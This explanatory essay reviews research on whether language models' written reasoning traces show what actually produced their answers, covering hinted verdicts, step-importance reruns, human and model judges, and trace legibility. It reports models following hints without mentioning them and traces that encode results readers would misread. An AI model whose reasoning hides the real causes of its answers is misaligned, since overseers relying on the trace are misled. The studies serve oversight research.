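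A model's written reasoning does not necessarily show what produced its answer. It looks like an explanation because it reads like a person thinking aloud and comes before the answer, where one would expect to find the cause.

### Why models write before they answer

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Her memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval she can read the board and add one word. She would write down results she needs later, perhaps in private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

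A language model works in a similar way:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here *S*ₖ is the text so far, *M* is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. The model can do only a limited amount of calculation in each round, and only the text carries results from one round to the next. Writing therefore lets it solve problems that need more calculation than one round allows.

Such notes can be essential to a calculation without describing it. Levy and colleagues use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and finally 42. To get the last number, it calculates

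$$1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1 = 42$$

but none of this appears in its notes. The program could also add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. Its notes would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52. The method would work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would get all of them wrong. This shows what is possible, not that real models write in code.

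### The reasons people give

People can also give fluent but wrong accounts of their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

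In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

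Nisbett and Wilson think people get such reasons from general ideas about what usually causes what. Their best evidence involves a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some readers saw a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the story affected people, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. People who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect as those readers reported. Readers apparently knew no more about what caused their reactions than they could have guessed without having them.

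On this account, people will often be right about their reasons, as long as the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew the causes of a decision, not whether they were aware of the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the four pairs and settled on the last. But somebody who wants to predict or challenge a decision needs to know its causes.

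### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A language model's answer can also depend on something a reader might not suspect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 100 stories whose authors had behaved badly, according to most readers. The model judged that the author was not in the wrong in 37% of cases. When the researchers added a hint favouring this verdict, the figure rose to 95%. In earlier studies by other researchers, models often followed such hints without mentioning them, much as shoppers didn't mention position.

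The comparison fails because the timing differs. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons can't have influenced the choice. A model writes its trace first and then uses it to produce the answer, so the trace can be one of the causes of the answer even if it describes the other causes badly. Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer would be closer to what Nisbett and Wilson did.

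Researchers can also rerun a model from exactly the same point in its text. Nisbett and Wilson could not return a shopper to the moment before she chose, so they had to compare groups of people.

### Measuring how much a step matters

Du and colleagues use such reruns to measure the importance of each step in a trace. They cut the trace off at some point, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches the same final answer as the original. This share is an estimate of the *value* of that point. The *advantage* of a step is the change in value that it brings about:

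$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *s* is the text so far and *a* is the next step. *V*(*s*) is the chance of reaching the original answer from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance after the model adds *a*.

Their main example comes from a trace for a competition geometry problem. The model first wrote, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and later, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The two self-checks look about equally important. The first didn't change the model's chance of reaching its answer, so its advantage was zero. The second led the model to find a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94% (from about 26 to about 47 successes in 50 reruns), an advantage of 0.42.

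Fifty reruns give only a rough estimate, and a long trace can have hundreds of steps, so some steps will seem to matter by chance. Du and colleagues therefore look for places where the value moves to a new level and stays there. They call a step consequential only if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the value by more than ten percentage points.

They applied the method to small models from the Qwen3 family, which answered 180 mathematics problems ten times each. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential by this standard, and responses to easy problems often had no consequential steps at all. In the story experiment, 58% of responses without the hint had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% of those with it. The hint usually settled the verdict so firmly that what the model wrote afterwards made little difference.

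However, a step can have zero advantage and still be necessary. Suppose a model has to work out how many metres a runner sprints in a week by doing three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. A competent model will work out that 3 × 60 is 180 however it begins, so its chance of reaching 540 is close to 100% both before and after it writes that calculation. The calculation has no advantage, even if the model couldn't have reached 540 without it. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a logical expression. Advantage identifies the steps where the model could easily have gone another way, but not every step that the answer depends on.

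Du and colleagues also found that switching on the smallest model's "thinking" mode, which produces much longer traces, raised the share of responses that were more likely than not to end correctly at every step. The share rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that thinking helps by ensuring that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the model wrote out the rest of its reasoning in every rerun, so a high chance of success at the start may only mean that it can reliably work out the answer once it starts writing.

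### Can anyone spot the important steps?

Du and colleagues then tested whether the text alone reveals which steps matter by having four Qwen language models read the responses and rate each step's advantage. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but even the best scored between a ninth and a sixth of the maximum the measurements allow. The researchers estimated this maximum by using half of the reruns to predict the results of the other half.

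They also trained versions of the judges on steps whose advantage they had already measured. The table shows how many of the steps that the better trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were really consequential.

| Model's final answer | Top-ranked steps that were consequential | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The judges may have done better on wrong answers because the decisive step was often just the statement of the answer, which is easy to recognise. They mostly failed to find the decisive steps in correct solutions.

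These results can't show how well a mathematician would do. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested people, though on a different task. They showed 80 graduates excerpts from two reasoning models' traces on simple mathematics problems. Each of 50 questions presented a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and asked which one of the four, if removed, would make the model write something else in place of the target. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

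One target sentence in a model's written reasoning was "Each sprint is 60 meters". Many readers would probably guess that the earlier sentence giving the length of a sprint influenced it most. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that line, the model started planning what to find instead of stating the distance.

The experiment shows that people are bad at telling which sentence influences the next one, but they may still have understood the arithmetic. The length of a sprint also appeared in the original question, so the model could get it from there when the researchers removed the sentence that stated it. Removing one sentence at a time can make a fact look unimportant only because it appears twice.

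### Which traces help people find mistakes?

People can also read a trace to check whether the answer is right, without asking what caused it. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people looked first at the model's plan, some at its key assumptions or results, and others for repetition, which they took as a sign of trouble. The interviewees had difficulty connecting premises to conclusions when a trace contained self-corrections or branches.

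*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the format of a model's written reasoning affects how well people can check it. The researchers had GPT-5 present its solutions in six formats and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the traces and asked 50 people to find it or report that there was none. The table shows four of the formats.

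| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | False alarms on sound traces | Correctly located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People's favourite format, a plan followed by a solution, was much worse than plain text for finding errors. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating an error, yet it caused the most false alarms. It may have made them more suspicious in general, which would help them catch real errors but also lead them to report imaginary ones.

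The differences in false alarms are less certain than those in finding errors. Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, and only some of those traces were sound, so the false-alarm rates for plain text and the plan could correspond to about two and five people, respectively. Lim and colleagues also note that the formats differed in length and wording, so layout may not be the only thing that mattered.

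Some mistakes are hard to see in any format. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one reasoning trace each, in which a model judged whether the behaviour in an illustrated story was acceptable. The researchers had put errors into some traces by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

| Trace | Readers who reported an error |
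|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to infer that a step is missing. A cause the model never mentions is even harder to notice, because the argument may seem complete without it.

People trusted the system more when they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82). Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered their odds of reporting an error by about 39% but did not increase their trust in the system. The fluent explanations of moles may have discouraged checking in a similar way.

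### Traces that help other models

Developers also use traces to train smaller models, and the most effective traces for this can be hard for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlapped in time. They compared four kinds of training text, including traces from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1's traces led to the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

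The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the texts, with 25 people for each kind. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Training text | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of R1's traces | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Traces that a program built from the relevant facts | 4.84 | 2.31 |

People found R1's traces the hardest to follow and the program's traces the easiest, although models trained on the program's traces had some of the lowest accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. Those explanations might be easier to read, but they could be unfaithful in the same way as other post-hoc explanations.

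R1's traces tend to be long, which could explain both results. A long trace gives a person more to read, and it may give a small model more worked steps to learn from. The experiment didn't separate the effects of length and content. It also measured only ratings, so it can't show whether people would have missed more errors in R1's traces.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, define legibility without human readers. They give a weaker model the first part of a stronger model's trace and let it finish the problem. They repeat this with longer and longer parts, then average the weaker model's accuracy. Here is an invented example with two traces:

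| Share of trace given | Trace A: weaker model's accuracy | Trace B: weaker model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 80% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | **62.5%** | **32.5%** |

Trace A helps all the way through. Trace B helps only at the end, perhaps because that is where it gives the answer.

Across about 84,000 traces from 12 models, more accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. A highly accurate model can therefore still write traces that others can use.

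Roytburg and colleagues checked that the rankings didn't simply reflect traces that revealed the answer early. Their measure is easy to apply on a large scale, and it tests whether a reader can use a trace, not just whether the reader likes it. But the reader is a weaker model, which doesn't read as a person does. R1 came third on this measure, even though people in the other study found its traces the hardest to follow.

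### Readable, valid and faithful

These studies all examine the same kind of text but measure different properties. A trace is *readable* if a person can follow it, *valid* if its steps lead correctly from the question to the answer, and *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the answer. Each property can occur without the other two.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every line of a solution. They trained one model on traces that belonged to other problems. It learned to write an orderly solution to an unrelated problem and then answer the real one. On problems of the lengths used in training, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 88% for a model that wrote no trace. The researchers didn't measure faithfulness, but the unrelated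 solutions, though readable, can hardly have produced the right answers.

A model's written reasoning can be valid without being readable or causing its answer. For example, a model that has memorised that 12 × 12 is 144 might write hundreds of lines of formal logic that correctly prove the result before answering. Few people could follow the proof, and the model would have given the same answer without it.

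**Faithful only.** Take the program that adds ten to each Catalan number in its notes, and suppose that it gets the fifth number wrong, calculating 15 instead of 14. It writes 25, reads this back as 15 and calculates

$$1\times15 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 15\times1 = 44$$

A language model writes the notes 11, 11, 12, 15, 25 and 54, then gives 44 as its answer. The notes correctly record, in code, the intermediate results that led to the answer. But an outsider can't read them, and the calculation they record is wrong.

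Real traces usually mix these properties. In one of Puduppully and colleagues' problems, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). A salt marsh has 21 manatees, three more than that number, and each manatee also has 21 salivary glands, one for every manatee in the marsh. The question is how many organs there are in the marsh. All the arithmetic wraps around at 23, like the hours on a 23-hour clock, so 18 + 21 gives 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 gives 14 in the whole marsh.

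A trace could add the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. Both numbers are 21, so the answer would still be 14, and every sum would be right. The trace would be readable but invalid. It might still be faithful, if the model did mix up the two quantities.

Such mistakes were more common on problems harder than those in training. Even a model trained only on valid traces wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers to the longest problems, which took 23 operations. In about half of those invalid traces, a reader could find the faults only by comparing the trace with the problem. A reader who saw a right answer and correct arithmetic would have had little reason to make that comparison.

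### When a model needs to write

Traces are more informative when a model can't do the task without writing. On problems with 15 operations, Puduppully and colleagues' standard model was right 98.8% of the time, while a model trained to answer without a trace was right only 24.7% of the time. That is not much better than the 15% or so it would have scored by always answering zero. If a model has to pass its intermediate results through the text, the text must contain information about how it reached the answer. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

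But a model can depend on a trace that people can't read. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces in which the first 30% of the sentences were word fragments in random order. It learned to write similar fragments, followed by ordinary sentences. None of its traces was valid, yet it correctly answered 75% of the problems with 15 operations, about three times as many as the model without a trace. The result shows that a trace's usefulness to a model doesn't prove that people can read it, but it doesn't describe ordinary traces, because developers wouldn't normally train a model on scrambled text.

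The defence also doesn't cover decisions that need little calculation. Suppose Pavel's bank replaces its risk model with a language model, which writes at length about his income and then refuses him. It could probably have refused him without writing anything. An auditor reruns it 50 times from the beginning and 50 times from just after the sentences about income. The model refuses him 48 times in the first set and 49 times in the second.

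Those sentences barely changed the chance of a refusal, but this doesn't prove that his income was irrelevant, since the model may rely on it every time. The auditor could test this better by changing his income and resubmitting the application, as she did earlier with his address. She doesn't need the full trace to do this. When Roytburg and colleagues did their study, several commercial developers provided only summaries of the traces.
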